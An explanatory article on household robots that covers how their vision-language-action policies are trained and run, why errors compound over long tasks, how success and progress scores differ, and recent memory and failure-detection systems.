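# Long tasks and difficult objects in household robotics: what current demonstrations show and do not show

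## What household robots are asked to do and how they are controlled

Household robots are built for domestic work such as washing up, laundry, tidying and making beds. Robot vacuum cleaners have done one narrow part of this work for over twenty years. The newer machines have arms and hands, and their makers want a single robot to handle most of the chores in an ordinary home. By late 2026 several companies had filmed such robots loading dishwashers, folding towels and making beds, mostly in clips of a few minutes. Doing the same work for hours in a home the robot has never entered is much harder.

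To clear a table into a dishwasher, for example, a robot has to find the dirty plates and glasses among things that should stay where they are, move from the table to the machine, and grip a wet wine glass differently from a fork. It also has to deal with a door that swings down, a rack that slides, and slots that take a plate at only one angle. The system has to keep track of what is already done, because a closed dishwasher looks the same full or empty. Loading alone requires several skills. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, lists separating stacked plates, picking up a glass with one hand and turning it so that the other can place it, and recovering after a bad grip or a collision.

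Roboticists call this handling *manipulation*: changing the position, shape or state of objects by touching them, as opposed to moving about. It is harder for robots than running or dancing. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything." In 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's world record. But Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a running track is predictable, whereas a T-shirt changes shape as soon as somebody lifts one corner. Shirts, bags and cables, all common in homes, are *deformable objects*.

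### Arms, wheels and legs

The simplest body is one or two arms bolted to a table. It can draw power from the wall and reach forward without risk of falling over. But it can work only on what is within reach, so a person has to bring the laundry to it and take it away.

A wheeled base lets a two-armed robot move around a single floor to reach what it needs. Wheels cost less to engineer than legs, and a wheeled robot stays upright when its power fails. However, it cannot climb stairs, and a small bedroom may not have enough open floor for it to turn.

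A walking humanoid can in principle go wherever a person can, including squeezing past a bed or bending down to a low rack. But most legged robots must balance constantly, and if their leg motors stop, they fall, possibly onto someone. The motors also get hot. Understanding AI cites an industry analyst's estimate that the G1, a common humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can now work for five to 15 minutes before it needs a ten-minute pause, though it is unclear how much this problem affects other companies' robots.

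Robots' hands differ as much as their legs do. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the start-up Physical Intelligence, describes running one program on fixed and wheeled robots, all with grippers that have two flat jaws. Figure's latest humanoid has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that, according to The Decoder, detect a force of three grams. These differences matter because a movement that works on one robot may fail on another.

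### How engineers make a policy

A *policy* is the program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements. Engineers wrote the movements of older industrial robots by hand. The policies in recent household clips are trained instead, usually starting from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images. A policy built this way takes an instruction in words and outputs movements, and is called a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

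*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, in 2023. Over 17 months, workers used *teleoperation*, controlling robots from a distance, to guide 13 robots through more than 130,000 short tasks in three test kitchens, such as picking things up and opening drawers. Google then took a model that could already interpret pictures and text and trained it on this data to output the corresponding robot commands. Because of the model's earlier training, RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in the robot data.

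The policy is trained mostly by imitation. In slightly simplified notation, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, c) over all the recorded data, where a is the next stretch of movement, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, c is the instruction, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that movement. This makes the policy more likely to do what the demonstrator did in that situation.

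A policy that imitates every recording also imitates the clumsy ones. To address this, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and included those labels in c. When the robot runs, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding comparison, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without the labels worse, while the model trained with labels kept improving. Labelling allowed the team to train on failed attempts, the robots' own earlier runs and episodes in which a person had stepped in to correct the robot.

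Teleoperation is slow and expensive because every hour of data takes up a robot and an hour of somebody's time. Researchers are therefore interested in video of people doing chores, which *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys. Human video contains no robot commands, so researchers have to link what a hand does to what a gripper should do. Figure has invested heavily in this kind of data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes after pretraining on a large dataset of human behaviour, against 9% for a model without it. *Pretraining* is the broad first stage of training, before the model sees data for the particular job.

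The next step is *fine-tuning*, further training on data from one task, place or robot, which can require only a modest amount of data. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to get a robot to turn a sock inside out. *LocoPilot* (2026) used 258 demonstrations, mostly of grasping, to adapt a model to a robot with a moving base. The model's developers had shown it only on fixed arms. In the project's last step, the researchers replaced the human operator with the model, which served as the policy and sent the same commands, at the same rate, through the same software.

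### How a policy runs

RT-2 controlled a robot arm in a loop. The model received one image and the instruction, and returned a short string of numbers that set a new position, angle and opening for the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the loop repeated, sometimes dozens of times to handle one Coke can.

Current models output a short burst of movement, called an *action chunk*, at each turn of the loop. π0.7 predicts 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds), then switches to a newer prediction. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a test suite for household manipulation, ran the older π0.5 in much the same way, using 16 steps out of 50. Chunks make motion smoother, but they briefly commit the robot to a plan based on an old image. If a glass starts to slip just after the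 camera frame, the robot can't correct for it until the next chunk.

Half a second of motion is too short to serve as a plan for clearing a table, so many systems add a slower layer that decides what to do next. In π0.7, this layer breaks "clean the kitchen" into a series of small instructions, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these instructions by voice, which the developers call coaching. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), when the robot was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without coaching, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team later trained the upper layer on those spoken instructions so that the robot could do the task without a coach.

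### The terms used to report results

A *long-horizon task* has many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil later steps. For example, a plate dropped on the open dishwasher door blocks the rack for every dish that follows.

The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. Figure's 56% is 237 successes in 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The tester decides what counts as the whole task. Figure, for instance, required all 13 to 15 toys to be in the basket and counted an attempt with only 12 as a failure.

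A *progress score* gives partial credit for the share of steps completed, and it is nearly always higher than the success rate. On a set of difficult tasks such as the inside-out sock, Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 52% and average progress of 72% for the same policies. Both numbers are useful as long as readers don't confuse them. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a policy that had to flip a pancake and serve it. It flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but got it properly onto the plate in only four, a success rate of 17%. An engineer can see from the results for each step that the problem is lifting the pancake, while a user needs the success rate to know how often the robot finishes the task.

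An *intervention* is any human act during a run that helps, corrects, resets or stops the robot, such as nudging a fallen spoon back within reach. Results mean little without a rule for counting interventions. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person made even one safety intervention.

*Transfer* means performing a learned task with objects or in places absent from the training data, such as folding a stranger's towel in a stranger's living room. If the robot gets no further training in the new setting, the test is *zero-shot*, though the task itself may be familiar. Figure's robots had never been in the 30 homes, but they had trained on tidying, bed-making and towel-folding elsewhere. Researchers also test transfer between robot bodies. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms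 for which it had no laundry data and succeeded 80% of the time. Expert human operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Success rates are generally lower on unfamiliar work, however. Ai and colleagues put them at 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with often above 90% for familiar tasks.

*Speed relative to a person* is the robot's time divided by a human's. On almost all of the Physical Intelligence tasks with the 52% success rate, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person would. The research group Epoch AI also looks at reliability, speed and transfer, along with cost, when it rates robots on individual tasks.

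### Four meanings of "long"

Claims about endurance often run together four things that have little to do with one another.

A long video may show only short tasks. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive posted four hours of footage of the company's robots working in the 30 rented homes (Adcock, 2026). The footage averages eight minutes per home and consists of separate runs of three chores.

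A task is long if it has many steps that depend on earlier ones, even if it takes little time. For example, the two humanoids in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* opened doors, hung up clothes and made the bed in under two minutes. Still, most of the tasks that roboticists call long-horizon are short by household standards. In January 2026 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who publishes lists of challenge tasks for robots, classed taking out the rubbish and frying an egg as long-horizon, and neither takes more than five minutes. People also assemble beds and paint rooms, jobs that take hours and in which early work constrains what can be done later.

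Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* mentions an hour of autonomous package handling. Working that long tests a robot's hardware and consistency, but each package is a separate task, and a mistake with one does not affect the next. The relevant measure for this kind of work is the *duty cycle*, the share of total time the robot spends working rather than charging or waiting.

Figure's robots have sorted packages, folded towels and loaded a dishwasher using the same model, trained on new data for each task. These demonstrations show breadth, but they do not show that a robot can do the tasks one after another, deciding for itself when to stop one and begin the next.

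### What to ask of a robot video

A demonstration video may be cut or sped up. A cut can hide a dropped plate or ten minutes of fumbling. Dipam Patel of Purdue University notes in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that companies sometimes disclose that a clip runs at two or four times normal speed. A robot that seems to keep pace with a person in a clip played at four times normal speed is taking four times as long.

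A video of a household robot may not reveal whether a person is controlling it. Years before the current boom, Stanford researchers released a video of their PR1 robot, and Hizook complained that viewers did not know it was entirely teleoperated. Patel advises assuming some human control unless the company explicitly says otherwise. A person may also be coaching the robot by voice, in which case the robot moves its own arms but the person does the planning. After the sale, some companies are likely to rely heavily on remote operators to control robots in customers' homes.

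Even a weak policy can produce a good clip, so it matters how many attempts the clip took. The pancake policy that succeeded in four of 23 runs would have roughly an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent.

A policy's performance can depend on whether the test room was in its training data, because policies can rely on their surroundings in ways nobody notices. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After they reorganised the lab, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. With very large datasets, even the developers may be unsure what is new to the policy. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of its air-fryer task, but after a long search the company found two episodes in its data of a robot closing an air fryer.

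In ordinary robot testing, as *AutoEval* (2025) describes it, a person stands by throughout, resets the scene between trials and scores the result. Figure's testers likewise set out the toys, towels and bedding before each run. In a home, the robot has to start with things wherever people, or its own earlier mistakes, have left them.

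## How small error rates add up over a long task

In January 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one continuous four-minute run in a full-sized kitchen. The robot walks to the dishwasher, carries the dishes across the room and stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. With its hands full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure counts 61 actions and says that nobody reset the scene, helped the robot or operated it remotely. The company believed that no humanoid had completed a longer or more complex task on its own.

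The Decoder called the run a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations, provided that it really involved no human help. But Figure published no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. It mentions "implicit error recovery" without saying how many errors the robot made or how it corrected them. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout. When Figure presented Helix 2.5 in September, Adcock called working in an unfamiliar home a "harder question".

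In another short sequence in March, according to Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room*, the same system sprayed and wiped a dirty surface, scooped toy blocks into a bin, threw a pillow back onto the couch and found the right button on a remote control to switch off the television. The Rundown Robotics reported that when Elon Musk publicly asked whether somebody was operating the robot remotely, Figure's chief executive replied that it was "fully autonomous". The two-minute bedroom run with two humanoids followed in May. Figure's *Helix 02 Makes the Bed* says the robots exchanged no messages, so each had to predict its partner's next move from its own camera images as they pulled at the same comforter. Neither post gives a success rate or a number of attempts.

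### Multiplying the steps

If a task has n steps, and the robot completes each one with probability p regardless of how the other steps turn out, the probability that it completes all of them is pⁿ.

A robot that gets each of the 61 actions in the kitchen right 99% of the time would finish 0.99⁶¹ ≈ 54% of its runs. At 99.9%, it would finish 0.999⁶¹ ≈ 94%. To finish 95% of its runs, it would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/61) ≈ 99.92% per action, or about one failure in 1,200 actions.

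A robot with p = 0.95 would finish only about one in 23 runs (4%), and a single video of a completed run cannot rule out a completion rate that low.

A robot is much less likely to complete a longer task without a failure. At the same pace, an hour of work contains 915 actions, and even a robot with p = 0.999 would have only a 40% chance of completing them all without a failure. With p = 0.99, the chance would be about one in 10,000. If the hour consists of 15 unrelated four-minute chores instead, the robot with p = 0.999 would complete about 14 of them on average.

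The calculation also depends on what counts as a step. A step in the formula has to be something that clearly succeeds or fails, such as putting a cup on the rack, and testers have to measure p for that same unit. Figure describes the bedroom run as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions", and Helix 02 updates its joint targets 200 times a second, or 24,000 times in two minutes. Those updates don't count as steps, because each one can correct a slight error in the one before it, five milliseconds earlier.

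### What a second try is worth

Robots can often retry a failed step, and this affects the result more than almost any other factor. The table shows results for a fairly unreliable robot, which fails 5% of its steps, under four assumptions about retries.

| Assumption | Chance that a step fails for good | Chance of finishing all 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 0.05 | 0.95⁶¹ = 4% |
| One retry after every failure | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.9975⁶¹ = 86% |
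| One retry, but one failure in ten cannot be undone | 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00725 | 0.99275⁶¹ = 64% |
| Unlimited retries, but one failure in ten cannot be undone | 0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.0052 | 0.9948⁶¹ = 73% |

If the robot can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. This raises its chance of completing the task from 4% to 86%, more than cutting the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% would.

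Some failures can't be retried, such as a broken glass or a fork that has fallen behind the machine. In the third row, a first failure (0.05) is final if it is permanent (0.1) or if it is repairable but the retry also fails (0.9 × 0.05). The success rate drops to 64%. Unlimited retries would recover only part of the loss because the permanent failures would remain, so preventing them would help this robot more than adding retries.

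The table assumes that the robot detects every failure. If it leaves a cup on the counter and moves on, it doesn't try again, so an undetected failure harms the run as much as one it can't fix.

### Why one error makes the next more likely

In a real task, the chance of failure at step 30 depends on how the first 29 steps went, so the steps are not independent. A policy that learns by imitation is trained mostly on situations that a competent person gets into. If the robot sets a bowl down a little too far to the left, the next camera image differs slightly from anything in the training data. The next movement is then likely to be a little less accurate, which makes the following image differ even more. Eventually the bowl may be lying on its side across two rows of the rack, where no demonstrator ever left it.

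The 86% in the table assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but a retry often starts from a worse position, with the glass tipped over or half out of the gripper. If retries work only 70% of the time, the probability that both attempts at a step fail is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and the robot finishes about 40% of its runs (0.985⁶¹) instead of 86%.

Some steps are also riskier than others. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) points out that how an error spreads can depend strongly on the robot's state and the geometry of the task, so a single rate may not describe a whole run. A one-centimetre error is harmless while the robot carries a plate through open air, but at the rack it can make the plate miss its slot. A few hard steps can therefore cause most of the failures. If 60 of the kitchen actions succeed 99.9% of the time and the remaining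 one succeeds 80% of the time, the robot finishes about 75% of its runs, and making the 60 easy actions perfect would raise that only to 80%.

Dependence between steps can also make the whole-task success rate higher than pⁿ. If a robot never failed in half of all kitchens but failed 2% of its steps in the other half, perhaps because of the lighting, its average p would be 0.99, which gives a pⁿ of 54%. It would actually finish every run in the first half and 29% of runs in the second, or 65% overall, so the average would overstate how well it works in the worse kitchens. pⁿ is therefore a rough guide to how reliable a robot must be for a long task, but a poor substitute for running the whole task many times.

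### The theory of compounding errors

In the standard account of this problem in robot learning, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total cost of an imitating policy can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε. Here π is the trained policy, π* is the demonstrator, T is the number of steps, and J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

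*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square simply. The probability that the policy makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εT²/2 when mistakes are rare, because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose after it. With ε = 0.01, a 61-step task loses 16 steps on average and a 122-step task loses 52. A policy that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.6 and 1.2.

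The T² formula is an upper limit. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, so the formula can't be improved without further assumptions, but a robot that can recover from its mistakes will do better. The result also assumes that each action is either right or wrong, and ε is measured only in situations the demonstrator encountered, although the robot may end up in quite different ones.

Ross and colleagues addressed this by collecting training data in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been at each point, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. After enough rounds, the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over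 immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the extra loss can again grow with the square of T.

DAgger's developers tested it on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. With a household robot, the expert is usually a person who watches the robot and corrects it. The corrected episodes in π0.7's training data serve much the same purpose as the expert's corrections in DAgger.

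### What later work changed

Robot movements are continuous, so no policy reproduces a demonstrator's joint angles exactly, and the original right-or-wrong definition of an error would count one at nearly every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measured how far the movements differ. They found that for some tasks, a simple policy's error grows exponentially with the task's length, rather than with its square, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away by themselves. A simple policy here is, roughly, one that responds smoothly to the current situation alone and adds either no randomness or the same amount everywhere.

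In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different physical systems equally well. A correction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other, and the policy cannot determine which one it is controlling. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent errors from growing exponentially. In the paper's simulations, policies that output action chunks also prevented this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that action chunks and deliberately varied demonstrations each avoid exponential error growth, though under different conditions.

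Chunks can greatly improve a policy's success rate. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared policies on Libero, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. On the Libero-10 tasks, policies that used chunks succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for policies that chose one movement at a time.

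Chunks leave the robot with fewer decisions to get wrong, but Lazzati and colleagues found that this was not the main reason chunking helps. They also tested policies that made a new decision at every step from a slightly old camera image. On the 90 tasks of Libero-90, these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for ordinary single-step policies. An older image helps because the robot had drifted less when the camera took it. Delay does not explain the whole benefit, since on a difficult tool-hanging task from another benchmark the delayed policy succeeded 52% of the time and chunks 75%. They attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each movement from many different earlier images.

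Some of what looks like accumulated error may instead arise because the demonstrated actions depended on what happened earlier. People opening a drawer in the Libero demonstrations often paused at the handle before pulling, and a policy given only the current image has no way to determine how long the robot has already paused. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested both explanations and found that this kind of dependence on the past usually mattered much more than compounding errors in its experiments. It is therefore unclear how much of a real robot's failure rate comes from drift. Under either explanation, the practical advice is much the same, which is to use chunks and train on a wide range of situations, including ones where something has gone wrong.

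### Why partial credit misleads

Even with chunks, current policies fail most of their runs on some long tasks. *HiLo-WAM* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested a model that predicts future camera images along with the robot's movements. The team trained it on 50 hours of teleoperated demonstrations and ran it on a Fourier GR-3 humanoid, with ten trials of each of three toy-block tasks: building a house, taking the house apart and taking a heart apart. Average progress was 6.9 points out of 10, but the robot completed the whole task in only ten of 30 trials (33%).

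The two numbers differ because the scoring rules give credit for partial progress. In the house-building task, the robot earns four points for lining up four orange blocks, two for attaching a triangular roof, two for lifting the house in one piece and two for setting it down so that it stays together. A run in which the house breaks apart as the robot lifts it can still score seven, slightly above the average. The 20 failed trials must have averaged a little over five points each.

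Figure's kitchen task would produce the same kind of gap between progress and success rate. A robot with p = 0.99 would complete an average of 45 of the 61 actions before its first failure, which is 74% progress, but its success rate would be only 54%. A robot that did everything except start the dishwasher would score 98% for progress without getting the dishes clean.

Progress and success can move in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with different lighting, a different tabletop background and added clutter, the older π0.5 model's average progress fell from 5.9 to 5.4, while its success rate rose from 23% to 27%. That rise is one extra success in 30 trials, so it may be chance. In a larger simulated comparison, on eight long tasks with 50 trials each, HiLo-WAM had a higher progress score than its rival StarVLA, 17.43 against 14.15, but both had a success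 rate of 6.5%.

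## Memory, planning and recovery during a task

Retrying a failed step can save a long task only if the robot detects the failure and keeps track of the steps it has finished. Many current policies do neither, because they choose each movement from the latest camera images alone. A wet plate in the sink looks much the same whether or not the robot has added soap, and a closed cupboard looks the same before and after the robot has searched it. A policy that receives only the image cannot distinguish these states, so it may skip the soap, add it twice or keep opening the same cupboard.

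In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested π0.6, a Physical Intelligence model that has no memory, on tasks that required remembering earlier events. In one, the robot watched a person put an object in one of four drawers and then had to open the right drawer. It succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. In another, it had to put exactly two scoops of coffee into a grinder. It succeeded 50% of the time, because at each point it was guessing whether to add another scoop.

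*Memory before Goal* (2026) reports a similar result for a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one task, a person touched one of several cans, leaving no trace, and the robot later had to act on that choice. In others, the robot turned away to fetch an object and could no longer see the person's cue when it needed it. Over six tasks with ten trials each, a policy with memory succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and one without memory succeeded in 22. Most of the tasks had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The researchers had trained both policies on the same tasks, with 15 demonstrations of each task.

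Developers have had two reasons to leave memory out of robot policies, according to Torne (2026) in *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*. Processing past images slows a policy down, and policies with memory often perform worse. In training demonstrations, the next movement usually resembles the previous one, so a policy that receives its own history can learn to copy its past movements instead of responding to the scene, a problem roboticists call *causal confusion*.

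### Multi-Scale Embodied Memory

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which adds two kinds of memory to π0.6. The short-term memory holds recent camera images and joint positions. The long-term memory is a short written note about what the robot has done so far.

During pretraining, the short-term memory covered the current image and five earlier ones, taken a second apart. For some tasks, the team later extended it to 18 images spanning 54 seconds. Short-term memory helps when the robot's arm blocks the view of an object or when a grasp has just slipped.

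To keep the policy fast enough, Torne and colleagues changed how it processes images. The model divides each image into n patches, and comparing every patch in K images with every other takes about n²K² operations. MEM compares each patch with the others in its own image and, in every fourth layer, with the patches at the same position in earlier images, which takes about Kn² + nK² operations. With 256 patches and 18 images, that is 1.3 million comparisons instead of 21 million. The model then passes on only the result for the current image, which includes information from the earlier ones.

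As in π0.7, a slower upper layer chooses the next small instruction and a lower layer turns it into movement. In MEM, each layer uses a different memory:

1. The upper layer receives the goal, the current image and the existing note. Along with the next instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", it outputs an updated note.
2. The lower layer receives that instruction, the goal and the recent images, and outputs a chunk of movement.

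The upper layer, π_HL(l′, m′ | o, m, g), takes the current observation o, the old note m and the goal g, and produces an instruction l′ and a new note m′. The lower layer, π_LL(a | o_recent, l′, g), takes recent observations, the instruction and the goal, and produces a movement a. The lower layer never receives the note, so something that happened ten minutes ago can affect the arm only through the instruction.

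To teach MEM to write notes, the team gave a language model the instructions from recorded runs, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise only what still mattered. For example, the note "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet" leaves out the colour of each bowl. A simpler version that kept a list of all past instructions did much worse. Human demonstrators rarely need to pick up the same bowl three times, but a robot may issue that instruction three times before it succeeds, and the resulting list is unlike anything in its training. MEM avoids this problem by leaving the note unchanged until the bowl is in the gripper.

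*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a planner keeps a running text note for a learned policy. It also reports fewer skipped steps, in simulation and on a real robot.

### What the memory tests measured

Torne and colleagues tested MEM on two chores that required up to fifteen minutes of memory. In one, the robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe and closed the doors and drawers afterwards. The team trained the robot on 42 recipes and tested five of them in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar objects. In the other, the robot cleaned a kitchen by putting food in the fridge, wiping the counter and washing dishes with soap and running water. Testers ran each policy ten times per recipe or task and gave a point for each item fetched or job done, usually six to eight points in all.

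The model with both memories performed significantly better than π0.6 without memory, and removing either memory hurt performance. Without the recent images, the robot sometimes got stuck scrubbing a plate or wiping a surface because it had no record of how long it had been doing so. Without the notes, it had no record of which recipe steps were complete or which doors it had opened. The robot also made a grilled cheese sandwich, which required cooking each side for 30 seconds to three minutes.

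These tasks are much longer than the few-minute clips common in household robotics, although ten runs can establish only a large difference between policies. The prompts also supplied part of the plan by giving the location of every item, such as a masher to be taken "from the top drawer to the left of the sink". The recipe test therefore measured whether the robot could keep track of a list, rather than whether it could search a kitchen without looking in the same place twice.

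MEM also changed how the robot retried after a failure. In one test, it had to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in the additional training data for that task. In another, it had to open a fridge in at most four grasps, without any visual clue about which side the hinge was on. The team trained policies with and without memory on the same human corrections, but only the policy with memory also received the failed attempt before each correction. According to Physical Intelligence, the robot without memory tended to repeat the failed movement, while the one with memory tried something else.

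Adding memory did not make the model worse at tasks that don't need it, such as folding shirts and building cardboard boxes. Torne and colleagues attribute this largely to varied pretraining data. A version that acquired memory only during later training was noticeably worse at using it. MEM's memory lasts for only one run, so the robot cannot use it to recall where it put the masher the day before.

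### HomeBody's map and skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that interprets images and text, to direct a Unitree G1. The system has no learned vision-language-action model. Astra calls skills from a library for walking to a location, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of a drawer. It specifies the target, for example by selecting an object in the camera image. The skill then runs, retrying locally if necessary, and returns the outcome so that Astra can choose the next skill.

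Before the robot does any chores, it explores the room, and Astra chooses where it should look. The robot records wide-angle video, depth images, laser scans and its own position. Astra uses these to build a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator, and the system stores images of objects with their locations. This spatial memory remains available after an object leaves the robot's view.

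In the kitchen-tidying run, a person asked the robot to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. Astra first had to work out which objects to keep, which to discard and where "the middle" was, for which it chose the kitchen island. For each object, it then had to send the robot to the right place, call the picking skill, send the robot to the island or the bin, and call the placing skill. The view changed each time the robot walked, so the system used its spatial memory and the reported outcomes to track what was left to do. The robot gathered the bags on the island and threw away the cartons over several trips.

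In a second, vaguer request, someone said they had forgotten their medicine, which was in a drawer outside the robot's view. The system found the drawer from its stored images, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

Huh and colleagues report no success rate, number of attempts or completion time for these runs. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 points out in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) that the medicine video is heavily sped up and that the tidying took a long time. It adds that the robot did no rummaging, which is common in everyday tidying. The project's clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer plays at 14 times normal speed, then at four times.

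The team had not trained the system in that kitchen, but the robot had explored it beforehand, so it is unclear how well HomeBody would cope if somebody moved the medicine after the exploration. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) tested one kind of change with the same models of robot and planner. A G1 walked to a bed, went to a fruit-and-vegetable area and found its way back to the same bed after researchers had switched off some of the lights. That task involved only walking, and nobody had moved the bed.

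### Detecting a failure before the run ends

HomeBody's planner relies on its skills to report what happened, but a learned policy usually does not do this. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a separate detector that monitors the policy from outside. At each decision, the detector receives eight camera images and the chunk of movement the policy is about to carry out.

The detector needs both the images and the planned movement because the same picture can mean different things. A cup on the table is normal before a grasp but signals failure if the robot should already have lifted it. Foresight passes both inputs to a *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. The prediction is a list of 1,408 numbers rather than a picture. Another network takes all the predictions since the start of the run and outputs a failure score between 0 and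 1. Zhang and colleagues trained this network using only the final outcome of each run, so nobody had to mark when a run went wrong.

The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that changes during the run, δ(t) = μ(t) + qσ(t). Here μ(t) is the average score at time t in a set of successful runs, and σ(t) reflects how much those scores vary. The researchers choose q so that only a set share of successful runs, for example 2%, should trigger a false alarm. This works only if the robot operates in conditions similar to those in which the researchers collected the runs.

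Most of the results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing scores 50%. For the real robots, Zhang and colleagues report *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

| Test | Average length of a successful run | Success rate of the policy watched | Foresight's result |
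|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, simulated tabletop | 253 steps | 61% | 94% balanced accuracy |
| ManiSkill-Long, simulated tabletop | 1,484 steps | 15–50%, depending on the task | 80% balanced accuracy |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, simulated household | 8,557 steps | Researchers aimed for half successes, half failures | 78% balanced accuracy |
| Real robot arms | about 1,200 steps | 8–65%, depending on policy and task | 0.79–0.93 ROC-AUC |

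On the household tasks, the best competing detector reached 64%. But the policies in these tests failed often, and a detector's alarms are less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 78% of failures and ignores 78% of successes. If the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the detector will flag about eight of the ten failures and about 20 of the successes, so most of its alarms will be false.

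The accuracy figures also count an alarm at any point in the run, even one too late for the robot to fix anything. A detector may need retraining for each policy. One trained on runs of ACT, an older policy, scored only 52% on runs of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovered from missing an object by picking up another and then returning to the first, which the detector could misclassify as failure. Foresight only raises the alarm, so another part of the robot has to determine what to do next.

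### The handover problem

A step can succeed and still leave the robot unable to do the next one. A gripper that has just opened a door may be at the wrong angle to pick up a cup. A robot may hold a dish securely but in a way that leaves no room for its hand inside the microwave. This is the *handover problem*, and a detector that checks only whether each step succeeded can miss it.

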